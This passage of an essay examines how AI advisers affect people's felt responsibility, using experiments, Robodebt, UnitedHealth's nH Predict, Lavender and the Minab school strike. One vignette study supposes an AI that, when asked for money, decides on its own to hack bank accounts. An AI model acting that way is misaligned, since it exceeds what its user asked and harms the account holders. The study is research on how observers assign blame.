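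The cadets completed three blocks of trials, with more computer support in each. In the first block, the computer only marked the danger zone around the enemy. In the second, it also showed the risk to allies on a colour scale, and in the third it recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. After each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average rating was 84 with the marked zone, 72 with the colour scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the difference between the last two was not quite statistically significant.

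The cadets felt less responsible when they had the colour scale, even though it recommended nothing. People may therefore share responsibility with a machine that only does part of the calculation.

To measure binding, the experiment had cadets estimate the delay between each confirmed choice and the tone that followed. Unlike the cadets' ratings, binding did not differ significantly with the level of support. It was weaker in the morally difficult trials, at about 119 milliseconds compared with 146 in the others. Salatino and colleagues suggest that cadets may have disengaged from a situation in which people on their own side could die.

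They also report a programming error that makes this result unreliable. The tone came after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the program may not have spread these delays evenly across the types of trial. Because the score subtracts each estimate from the average delay of 500 milliseconds, binding in the difficult trials would look weaker than it was if those trials had too many long delays.

In the same team's later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators without AI support, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. The implicit measure of agency was higher in the difficult trials than in the others, the opposite of the pilot's result.

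The results for stated responsibility and implicit agency come from different comparisons. Cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI than without one, while their implicit agency was higher in difficult trials than in easy ones. Cadets could feel more agency in difficult trials whether or not an AI was advising, so these results don't establish that the AI strengthens an implicit sense of responsibility while lowering the stated one.

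The cadets felt less responsible with both AIs, probably because they gave the machine a share in whatever they decided with its help. If they had only wanted an excuse for attacking, the conservative AI should have left their sense of responsibility intact. They were partly right to give the AI a share, since it did sway their decisions. But they were still answerable for those decisions, much as a commander who takes bad advice from a lieutenant is answerable for the order.

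### A partner that could act

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, did find a single change that moved the two measures in opposite directions. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if they waited until it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others with "Bobby", a virtual partner with a smiling face. Bobby was a program that stopped the circle on 30 per cent of trials, and only when it was close to its full size.

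A tone sounded at the key press, and the circle changed colour after a delay. After each trial, participants reproduced that delay and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The first experiment had 123 participants. The second had 102 and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control, experiment 1 | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
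| Felt control, experiment 2 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced delay ÷ actual delay, experiment 1 | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Reproduced delay ÷ actual delay, experiment 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A lower ratio means stronger binding. The researchers kept only the trials in which the participant acted, so the circles over which people felt less control were ones they had stopped themselves. Bobby could have acted in those trials but did not.

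The fall in felt control is well established, but the increase in binding may not replicate. In the two experiments combined, the ratings are more than a thousand times as probable if Bobby's ability to act lowers felt control as they are if it makes no difference. The corresponding figure for the increase in binding is only about three. Binding also did not differ significantly between the condition in which Bobby could act and the one in which he only watched.

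If the rise is real, it may come from having a choice. When participants were alone, they had to act or lose the most points, but with Bobby they could leave the job to him, so pressing the key was more of a decision. Salatino's pilot fits this explanation, because the cadets always had the same two options and their binding did not change with the level of support.

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) varied choice directly and found otherwise. In their second experiment, 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, a synthetic voice announced the direction before the ghost moved. Participants mostly judged that they had caused the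 movement when they chose the direction and that they had not when the computer chose, but binding was no stronger when they chose.

Le and colleagues also propose that people unconsciously distinguish their own actions more sharply when someone else could have produced the same effect. This predicts stronger binding with any partner who can act. *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* compared a human, a humanoid robot and a bare servomotor as partners in a joint task with 28 people, and the implicit measure dropped sharply with the servomotor. This result is consistent with the proposal only if people did not regard the servomotor as an agent.

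Mental effort is a poor explanation for the binding result. Guessing what Bobby will do takes attention, but earlier research links a heavier mental load to weaker binding, the opposite of this result. Effort does help explain the ratings. Deciding whether to act is harder when another party might act, and people may feel less control over a decision they found hard.

The same would be true of a human partner, although the researchers told Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, that they had not tested one in these experiments. In the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, participants reported less control whether they believed their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. So some of what looks like displacement onto a machine may be ordinary diffusion of responsibility.

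Binding and ratings may have diverged simply because they measure different things. Participants who stopped the circle never had reason to doubt that their key press had worked, but with Bobby there, the outcome no longer depended on them alone, and their ratings reflected that. Didion's participants showed the opposite split. They judged that they had caused the ghost's movement but showed no binding to it. However, the delay they estimated ran from the computer's voice to the movement, so it didn't start with their own action. Ratings are better evidence of whether operators place responsibility on a system, even though people can skew their answers.

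### Taking more of the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report that people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loan applications in a team with either an AI system or a second employee. Participants then learned that an investigation had found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but not which member had caused the problem. They divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

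In three studies, participants imagined themselves as the employee. They assigned themselves 48, 59 and 56 points when their partner was an AI, compared with 41, 48 and 45 when it was a colleague. Other participants judged a fictional employee, assigning about 64 or 65 points when the partner was an AI and 51 to 55 when it was a human. The effect was about as large for a trivial filing error as for falsified financial records.

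Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits set by others, so they treat the human as the one who could have decided differently. This belief accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility rose in the study that measured it. Two other explanations failed. People saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility, and the AI did not threaten their sense of self-worth.

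Whether these results conflict with the earlier ones depends on who was judging and on what the researchers compared.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | Overseers, after a crash | Own responsibility | One option or several | Lower with one |
| Salatino and colleagues, pilot | Cadets, after each block | Own responsibility | More or less computer support | Lower with more support |
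| Le and colleagues | Players, after each trial | Own control | Virtual partner or alone | Lower with partner |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Readers of a scenario | Own or another employee's share | AI partner or human partner | Higher with AI |

Nyilasy's studies have no condition in which the employee works alone. Such an employee would have to take all 100 points on the studies' slider. The employee's share is between 48 and 59 with an AI partner, and lower with a human colleague. People could therefore feel less responsible with an AI than on their own, as the cadets did, and still feel more responsible than they would with a colleague. An insurer's reviewers who used to decide alone will probably feel less responsible when given a model, but those who used to decide with a medical adviser may feel more responsible if the model replaces the adviser.

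The slider also forces participants to divide responsibility between the human and the software. A participant who thinks that software cannot be responsible for anything has to give all the points to the human, and may do so without feeling any guiltier.

Nyilasy's result conflicts with the experiment by Feier and colleagues, which also compared a machine with a human but found that decision-makers rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to the machine. Part of the reason may be that guilt and a share of responsibility are different things. Nyilasy's participants also only imagined the error, so accepting blame for the fictional loan had no consequences for them.

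In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. An experiment that assigns everyone an AI partner includes many people who would never have used one to avoid responsibility, so it may underestimate how much people shift responsibility to AI when they can choose whether to use it.

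### Felt responsibility and conduct

Bandura argued that displacing responsibility makes it easier to harm others. Salatino and colleagues expected cadets who felt less responsible to attack more often, and they cite a 2022 study by their co-author Emilie Caspar that links a stronger sense of agency to more prosocial choices. In the pilot, cadets rated their responsibility 25 points lower with the recommendation than with the marked zone alone, but the share of attacks did not change significantly. Cadets made the choice with the lowest expected losses in 92.6 per cent of trials with the colour scale and 95.8 per cent with the recommendation.

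The recommendation in the pilot always minimised expected losses, so a cadet who followed it did well without feeling very responsible. So did the drone overseers whose only selectable action was the correct one. Reduced responsibility becomes dangerous when the advice is bad and a better option is available, and neither experiment tested this. The 2025 experiment came closer, because an aggressive and a conservative AI can't both be right about the same target. To link displaced responsibility to behaviour, researchers would need to show that the cadets who felt least responsible also followed bad advice furthest.

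In the money experiment, people who involved the AI did behave differently, giving the recipient significantly less. Prosocial people involved it more often than selfish ones, which fits Bandura's account, since people with stricter standards have more self-condemnation to avoid. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some may have already meant to keep more of the money and used the AI as cover.

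The pilot is small, but it helps with the earlier problem of cause and excuse. The cadets never learned how many allies had died, so they had no bad result to explain away when they rated their responsibility. They felt less responsible simply because of how they had made the decision. The claims reviewer is in the same position, because she never learns what happened to her patient.

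## Spreading responsibility across an organisation

Unlike the cadets in Salatino's pilot, who decided alone with a computer, the claims reviewer works in an organisation where many people contribute to each denial. This can also make her feel less responsible, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Her insurer takes at least five steps to refuse the man with the broken hip three more weeks of care.

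| Stage | Task | What the person could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Sets a lower budget for long stays | "I don't decide about individual patients." |
| Developer | Trains a model on past claims | "My model only predicts recovery times." |
| Model | Marks the request "deny" | (No person acts at this step) |
| Reviewer | Approves the recommendation | "I follow the policy, and patients can appeal." |
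| Executor | Sends the letter and stops payment | "I only send what the reviewer approved." |

Nobody in this chain has to decide that a man who can't climb his stairs should go home.

Under the rule B > r(1 − p)H, dividing responsibility can lead people to approve a denial that each would have refused alone. If the benefit of complying is still 10, the harm of a wrong denial is 100 and the model is 80 per cent accurate, the expected harm is 20. Someone who decides alone and feels fully responsible (r = 1) refuses, because 20 exceeds 10. If the denial needs three people's approval and each feels a third of the responsibility, the expected harm that each feels responsible for falls to about 6.7, so all three approve.

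Their reasoning is mistaken, because each of the three could still have stopped the denial, and adding more approvers doesn't reduce that power. Other people in the chain have less power to stop it. If the clerk refuses to send the letter, a colleague will probably send it the next day. So when someone says she had only a small part in a decision, it matters whether the decision could have gone ahead without her.

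### Giving orders and relaying them

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) compared two positions in a chain of command. In their first experiment, 40 participants worked in pairs. One gave orders from inside a brain scanner and could see on video the other's hand receiving real, mildly painful electric shocks. As commanders, participants chose whether to order a shock, and either a member of the research team or a simple robot pressed the button. As intermediaries, they relayed the experimenter's orders to the team member, who pressed the button. They earned five euro cents per shock in both roles.

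Commanders ordered about 24 shocks in 60 rounds, whether a human or the robot carried them out. Intermediaries relayed about 25 of the 30 shocks the experimenter ordered, and ten people refused to relay some or all of them. Participants rated their own responsibility at 81 or 82 per cent as commanders and 56 per cent as intermediaries.

The researchers describe the brain's response to the victim's pain as equally low in commanders and intermediaries. However, only 23 people had usable scans, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between the two roles. The researchers judged the response to be low by comparing it with their earlier study, in which other participants pressed the shock button themselves and showed more activity in several regions linked to empathy. On a second measure, a pattern of activity across the whole brain that tracks the sight of others in pain,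 intermediaries responded less than people who had freely pressed the button, but commanders did not clearly differ from those people. The evidence for a dulled response is therefore stronger for people who relay orders than for people who give them.

A second experiment, with 48 people, measured intentional binding and found no difference between commanders and intermediaries, or between human and robot executors. The ratings did differ, at 86 per cent for commanding the robot, 76 per cent for commanding a human and 56 per cent for relaying orders. Salatino's cadets also differed in their ratings but not in binding.

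One of the commanders' brain responses to the victim's pain, a wave called the P3, was stronger when the robot carried out their order than when a human did. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can shift some responsibility to a human subordinate but not to a robot that has no intentions. A small third experiment fits this explanation. When a robot carried out every order, the P3 was about twice as large in commanders as in intermediaries. The second experiment, in which a human carried out the orders, had found no clear difference between the two roles.

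But commanders ordered as many shocks through the robot as through a human, and the size of a commander's P3 was unrelated to the number of shocks they ordered. Commanders in whom a later brain wave was stronger ordered fewer shocks, as did those who felt more responsible. These correlations can't show whether feeling responsible led anyone to order fewer shocks.

People may therefore shift less responsibility to a machine below them, such as a drone that fires when its pilot orders it to, than to a human subordinate. The three experiments did not test a machine above the operator, because a human experimenter gave the orders and the robot only pressed a button. The claims reviewer receives her recommendation from a machine that she may regard as an expert, and she can shift responsibility upwards to it even if she could not shift any downwards to a robot.

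### Sharing a selfish choice

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, gave a person and a computer equal say in a decision. Some of their 399 participants decided alone whether to take €12 and leave another person €2, or to give both €10. Others decided in pairs. If both members of a pair chose the unequal split, each got €12 and the recipient got €2; otherwise everyone got €10. In a third version, a computer chose in place of the second member, who still received the money. The computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

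If the partner chooses the unequal split half the time, sharing the decision halves the stakes of a person's own choice. By choosing the unequal split, the person gains €1 on average instead of €2, and the recipient loses €4 instead of €8. In both cases, the recipient loses €4 for every €1 the person gains. The partner gains too, which might be a reason to choose the unequal split more often when deciding together, but the payoffs provide no other reason.

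Participants who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a 100-point scale, than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with the computer felt about as responsible as those with a human partner, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with the computer and least common alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. Differences in guilt were not significant either.

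The published version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), likewise reports no effect of the partner's type on how responsible participants felt. An earlier draft with the same title, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a strong effect. The result may depend on the measure. Participants felt 19 points more responsible for the second member's money when a computer decided in that member's place than when the member decided. This is reasonable, since the member could no longer look after it.

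The computer partner apparently reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as a human partner did, while Caspar's robot reduced it less. This may be because the robot followed its commander's orders, whereas the computer could prevent the unequal split by itself. If so, the reviewer's model is more like the computer, because its output helps determine what happens to the patient.

### Robodebt

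Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked the clarity of laboratory games, in which everyone knows the rules and who makes which choice. Officials disagreed about whether the scheme's rules were lawful, and most of the people affected could not see how the government had calculated their debts. The scheme used automated income averaging and no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme divided the annual figure evenly among 26 fortnights.

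A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 in earnings averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The program would treat her as having hidden A$500 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and she would owe money unless she could prove otherwise.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, examined who was responsible for this in its *Report* (2023). In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal left out their advice and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed.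 Morrison rejected the finding. Because one department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the legislation, officials in each could regard the scheme's legality as someone else's responsibility.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. The scheme left that work to recipients, who had to find old payslips and enter the figures online. If they did not, the program used their average income, and in many cases no officer checked the result before the department demanded the money.

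The staff who remained could see some of the errors but had little power to correct them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 that the system was raising debts people did not owe. Other staff testified that managers had told them to send callers back to the website. Private debt collectors then pursued some of the debts. When recipients appealed, tribunal members ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department continued to use averages and did not challenge those rulings in court, where a judgment would have been public.

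The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that one such debt was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Few operators approved anything in Robodebt, so it is better evidence about the people above them than about operators who defer to a machine. Lawyers, senior officials, a minister and tribunal members each dealt with part of the problem, and for four years none of them stopped the scheme.

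### nH Predict

The American insurer UnitedHealth has used a program called nH Predict since 2019, and there is a dispute over whether human reviewers really make the coverage decisions. The dispute involves older people in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health benefits. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued, alleging that the company used the program to end coverage of patients' care following a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies this.

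UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the chain from the company's side. The company's subsidiary naviHealth runs nH Predict, which uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) see these estimates and can approve further care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and decide based on the patient's individual records. If coverage is to end, the nursing facility notifies the patient, who receives a detailed explanation only after appealing.

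| Question | UnitedHealth's position | Plaintiffs' allegation | The court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denies coverage? | Physicians, without relying on nH Predict | The program, in place of physicians | Has not decided |
| What is the program for? | Planning discharge and helping to set review dates | Denying care | Ordered the company to produce documents on its purpose and use |
| What did managers tell staff? | Pay and disciplinary records are irrelevant to the case | Staff had to keep stays close to the prediction or face discipline | Ordered the company to produce records on training, pay and evaluation |

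Even if the company's account is entirely correct, the program would still have some influence through the review dates. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to next assess whether a patient still needs care, though the company says they make the final choice. Suppose two patients recover equally slowly, but the program predicts 15 days for one and 25 for the other. If the coordinator follows the predictions, the first patient faces a possible denial ten days earlier. The physician who then reads the file may judge it carefully and never see the prediction, but the prediction helped determine when the file arrived.

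Each person in this chain also has good reason to feel that somebody else decides. The coordinator only refers the case, and the physician judges a case that a colleague has already found doubtful. The nursing facility's staff pass on a decision they did not make and may have opposed.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March cites a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This doesn't establish the cause, because naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as a program, and any of them could have raised denials. The court treated the change as a reason to let the plaintiffs see documents from before and after 2019, but left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later.

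In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. They depend on whether the company kept a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on the merits or on whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the case would be ready for trial in about December 2027, but the court has since asked both sides to propose new dates.

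### Blame from outside

People who feel less responsible do not necessarily receive less blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident can fall on the person nearest to it, even when that person had little control over the system. She named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

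An operator who feels as detached as Caspar's intermediaries, or as Faas's overseers who had only one option, has less reason to check a recommendation but may still take most of the blame if it turns out badly.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how observers divide blame. British and American participants read about a person and an AI system whose actions led to bank accounts being hacked, and rated how much each was to blame from 0 to 100. The researchers varied who gave the instruction and who chose the crime.

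| Scenario | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

In the third scenario, which is closest to an operator's position, observers blamed the human much more than the AI that gave the instruction. Carro and Lagnado think this is because observers see a person as much freer to refuse than a program. Nyilasy and colleagues explained their own results similarly. The comparison with a claims reviewer is imperfect because everyone knows that hacking a bank is a crime, while approving a denial is an ordinary part of her job. Observers might therefore judge her more leniently.

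AI can also take some of the blame off a person. In Longin, Bahrami and Deroy's *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), 746 people judged a driver whose car had an AI warning system. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100, if the system had been active than if it had been off. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI, but gave the two about equal credit when the driver avoided the crash, which is roughly the pattern that Elish describes.

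In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device and concluded that responsibility was no longer shared. Participants held the device no more responsible when it was active, but the driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points. That drop was not significant in the main analysis, but it is large enough to leave some doubt that only AI lowers the driver's rating.

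Diffusion of responsibility also affects the people who judge a harmful act. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants blamed the user less, while their view of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each party separately rather than dividing a fixed total. An organisation could therefore make its staff look less culpable just by describing its software in more detail.

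Blame sometimes reaches senior people rather than the lowest person in the chain. The Robodebt commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, directed its most serious findings at ministers and senior officials. Without such an inquiry, outsiders depend largely on the organisation's own account of who decided. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny care. If that is accurate, those physicians are properly answerable for the denials, but if the plaintiffs are right, the company is attributing a program's decisions to 122 doctors.

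## Labels, scores and numbers that hide the harm

Suppose UnitedHealth's account is accurate, and a physician reads each file herself and knows that the decision is hers. She could still end a patient's care with a clear conscience if nothing she sees looks like harm. In the rule B > r(1 − p)H, her r is 1 but her H is close to zero. Several of Bandura's mechanisms work this way. They change how the act, its effects or its victims appear to a person without reducing her sense of responsibility.

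These mechanisms matter most in military targeting, where the harm is death and AI systems now produce much of what officers see before approving a strike.

### What the officer sees

An intelligence officer's screen might read "Item 212. Score 87. Expected civilian deaths 12, limit 15. High priority." He can approve or reject the item. The information may all be accurate, but he could approve the item without thinking that he is about to kill a man and the family upstairs.

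| Mechanism | On the screen | What the officer would otherwise have to think about |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemistic labelling | "Approve item 212" | Ordering a man's death |
| Dehumanisation | A score of 87 | Who the man is and what he has done |
| Minimising consequences | 12 expected deaths, limit 15 | The people who live in the building |
| Moral justification | "High priority" | Whether killing him serves the purpose of the war |
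| Advantageous comparison | "More accurate than manual selection" | Whether this identification is correct |

A number can also draw attention to harm. Without an estimate, the officer might never consider the neighbours, and 12 expected deaths should trouble him more than no estimate at all. The limit on deaths is the greater problem. If 15 are permissible, estimates of 2 and 14 lead to the same decision, so he has little reason to look for a way to bring 14 down to 2.

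A strike can also fall within a set limit and still be unwise. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser advises on whether the forces could strike lawfully, and a policy adviser on whether they should. After a lawful strike on a senior commander in a crowded district, local people may still stop cooperating with the army. No fixed rule determines whether forces should strike, so that question is easier to overlook than the legal one when a screen shows only scores and limits.

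In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She argues that it requires treating everyone affected by a strike as a human being and not as a datapoint. No officer can know everyone in a building, so this may ask too much if taken literally. But an officer can know that there are children in it, and the screen he uses may or may not show this.

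### Experiments on wording

In the shock experiment that Bandura published with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975, some supervisors overheard an assistant describe the problem solvers as perceptive and understanding, and others heard them called an animalistic, rotten bunch. The degrading words increased the shocks more than shared responsibility did. Their effect was especially strong when the shocks failed to improve the problem solvers' work, so it is hard to argue that the supervisors were only trying to teach. Supervisors who heard the humanising words gave mild shocks whether or not they shared responsibility and whether or not the punishment worked.

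A risk score is not an insult, so the degrading description is a poor match for what an AI system displays. The humanising description may be more relevant. If a few kind words kept people lenient even when they shared responsibility, a screen that shows no trace of the person removes a fairly strong protection.

The closest evidence on euphemism is *Controlling the narrative* (Walker and colleagues, 2021), in which 1,906 Americans judged actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". They judged the same action more favourably when it was described with the agreeable term. They also considered both descriptions largely truthful, and thought better of someone who used a euphemism than of someone who lied. An organisation can therefore use softer terms with little damage to its reputation.

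The wording had a smaller effect, but still some, when the researchers added a detailed account of what the action involved. This suggests that euphemisms work in two ways. First, people who read a vague term imagine something milder than what happened, so they have the facts wrong, as does someone who overtrusts a machine. Second, people judge the act more gently even when they know what it was, which is better evidence of moral disengagement.

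Participants in that study judged other people's actions on paper and did no harm themselves, and none of the experiments with AI advisers described so far changed the words the machine used for the act or the victim. The claim that an AI system's wording makes operators harsher therefore remains an inference from the older research on people. A simple test would give claims reviewers identical files and recommendations, but ask half of them to "close the episode" and half to "send the patient home". The reviewers should also estimate the harm of a wrong denial, to show whether the wording changed how much harm they expected or only how much that harm bothered them.

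### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, described how the Israeli army used AI to select people to kill in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems. Lavender marked people, while another system, the Gospel, marked buildings.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on features they shared with known members. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and at one point there were 37,000 of them. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. Whether an army may kill someone at all depends on whether that person counts as a fighter,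 and the army was deciding this partly by adjusting a number.

In the first weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. At that rate, one person working full time could go through all 37,000 names in about five weeks, compared with about 18 years at an hour per name.

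Officers also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. These limits make Lavender stronger evidence of moral disengagement than a case of mistaken identity would be. An officer who approves a strike with 15 expected civilian deaths knows that people who have done nothing will probably die, and that their deaths are acceptable under the army's limit.

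He may think it really is acceptable. The officers had lost friends or relatives on 7 October, and some presumably believed that destroying Hamas justified these deaths. Dahl and Waltzer would call that a moral judgment, however mistaken, and the testimony doesn't rule it out. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He may have been right that the machine was more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't explain why killing should feel easier.

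The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it was entitled to attack. It also said that analysts examined each target independently and that officers assessed the expected civilian harm from each strike.

A later investigation supports the testimony about how many civilian deaths were permitted. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack, but said that its forces had continued to follow the law. The 20-second figure still depends on Abraham's sources alone. They chose to speak to a journalist and may not be typical, but they were describing their own conduct, and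 their accounts did not flatter them.

If the army's description is right, Lavender is only a filing system and the officers made every decision themselves. That would weaken the claim that a machine chose the targets. We still wouldn't know how carefully the officers checked the files, and their moral detachment would need another explanation, such as grief, hatred or the limits their commanders set.

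### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in the campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. It worked with Anthropic's language model Claude, which, according to The New York Times (2026), helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US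 forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

AI's part in this strike is harder to establish, because by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the fullest account, by Bloomberg reporters who spoke to people involved in the internal review. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground there for years. According to the retelling in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

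Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, used Maven to prepare in minutes target lists that would have taken hours in earlier wars. Some trusted its recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) points out that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

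Former military officials quoted by Military Times said that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had supplied Maven with stale data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These claims are compatible with Bloomberg's account. People made the original error, and Maven quickly passed it on to staff who may have assumed that a sophisticated system had already checked the data.

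Members of Congress have asked for more information but received little. In May the head of Centcom said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Their warning was about such systems in general and does not establish what Maven contributed in Minab.

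If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff who approved the target thought they were attacking a military base, so they were probably not morally disengaged in Bandura's sense. "Revolutionary Guard facility" was a false description of the school rather than a euphemism for it. Blunter language on the screen would not have saved the children, because the record itself was wrong and someone had to correct it.

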